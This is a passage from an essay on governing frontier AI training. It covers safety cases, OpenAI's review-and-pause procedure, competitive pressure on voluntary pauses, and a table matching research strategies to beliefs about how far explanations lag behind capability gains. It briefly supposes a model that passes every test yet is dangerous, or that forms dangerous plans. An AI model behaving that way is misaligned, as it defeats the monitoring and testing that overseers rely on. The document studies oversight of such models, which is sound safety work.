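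A developer can also make further training conditional on evidence, without fixing a length of time in advance. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from deployment to training. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

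As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines set out a procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how the team will discourage bad behaviour during training, as well as safeguards such as isolation and monitoring that would work even on a model nobody understands.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
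3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If staff do not respond in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. A new discovery that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, should also lead to a pause.
5. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or sampling the model's behaviour again, and OpenAI publishes what they find.

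The procedure allows a team to train a model it can't explain, provided it has other evidence. The investigations in the final step might show which part of the training caused a failure, just as the controlled experiments on random rewards showed what caused misleading gains. The team would learn more about the training recipe than about the mechanism, but it can often understand the recipe much sooner.

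OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each level of capability brings new complexity. Engineers know a lot about how metal and reactors fail, but a safety case for a frontier model has to rely heavily on tests, and an unexpected gain can make earlier test results unreliable. The guidelines would help most if teams repeated the safety case during a run and compared the model with their expectations.

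The reviewers also work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI's answer is to hold senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case, consider safety in their performance reviews, and give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the evidence. That is better than an unrecorded judgement, but outsiders would still depend on OpenAI to apply its own rules. By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases.

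Competition is the main objection to slowing down. OpenAI complained that its pause had been costly and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development at about the same time, which suggests that both OpenAI and Anthropic doubt a voluntary pause can last. OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Until those questions are settled, conditional training is likely to produce pauses of weeks, which help with security and testing but do little to close a gap of many months between a gain and its explanation.

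### Which strategy suits which belief

The choice between these strategies depends on how long explanations will lag behind gains, how well developers can predict new gains, and whether small or visible failures will come before serious ones. Researchers disagree about all three. A developer can pursue several strategies at once, but each deserves a larger share of the effort if the developer holds the beliefs in its row.

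| Strategy | Lag | Predictability | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain models faster | AI tools or new methods can cut it to months, or powerful systems are still many years away | New kinds of model may appear without notice, so knowledge has to carry over to them | A model could behave well in every test and still be dangerous |
| Use partial understanding | Complete explanations will come too late, but useful signals can come early | New models will resemble old ones closely enough for researchers to rebuild their probes quickly | Signs appear inside a network before they appear in its behaviour |
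| Rely on tests | It will stay long, whatever researchers do | Developers can foresee how people will use a model and test for it | Small, recoverable failures come before large ones |
| Choose readable models | It is long for ordinary networks but short for networks designed to be understood | Developers can tell in advance which training choices will make a model harder to read | Dangerous plans need enough reasoning to leave a readable trace |
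| Slow training or set conditions | It is long, but researchers can close it if they get more time | Large gains may arrive suddenly, and past tests may not cover them | Serious failures may come with little warning |
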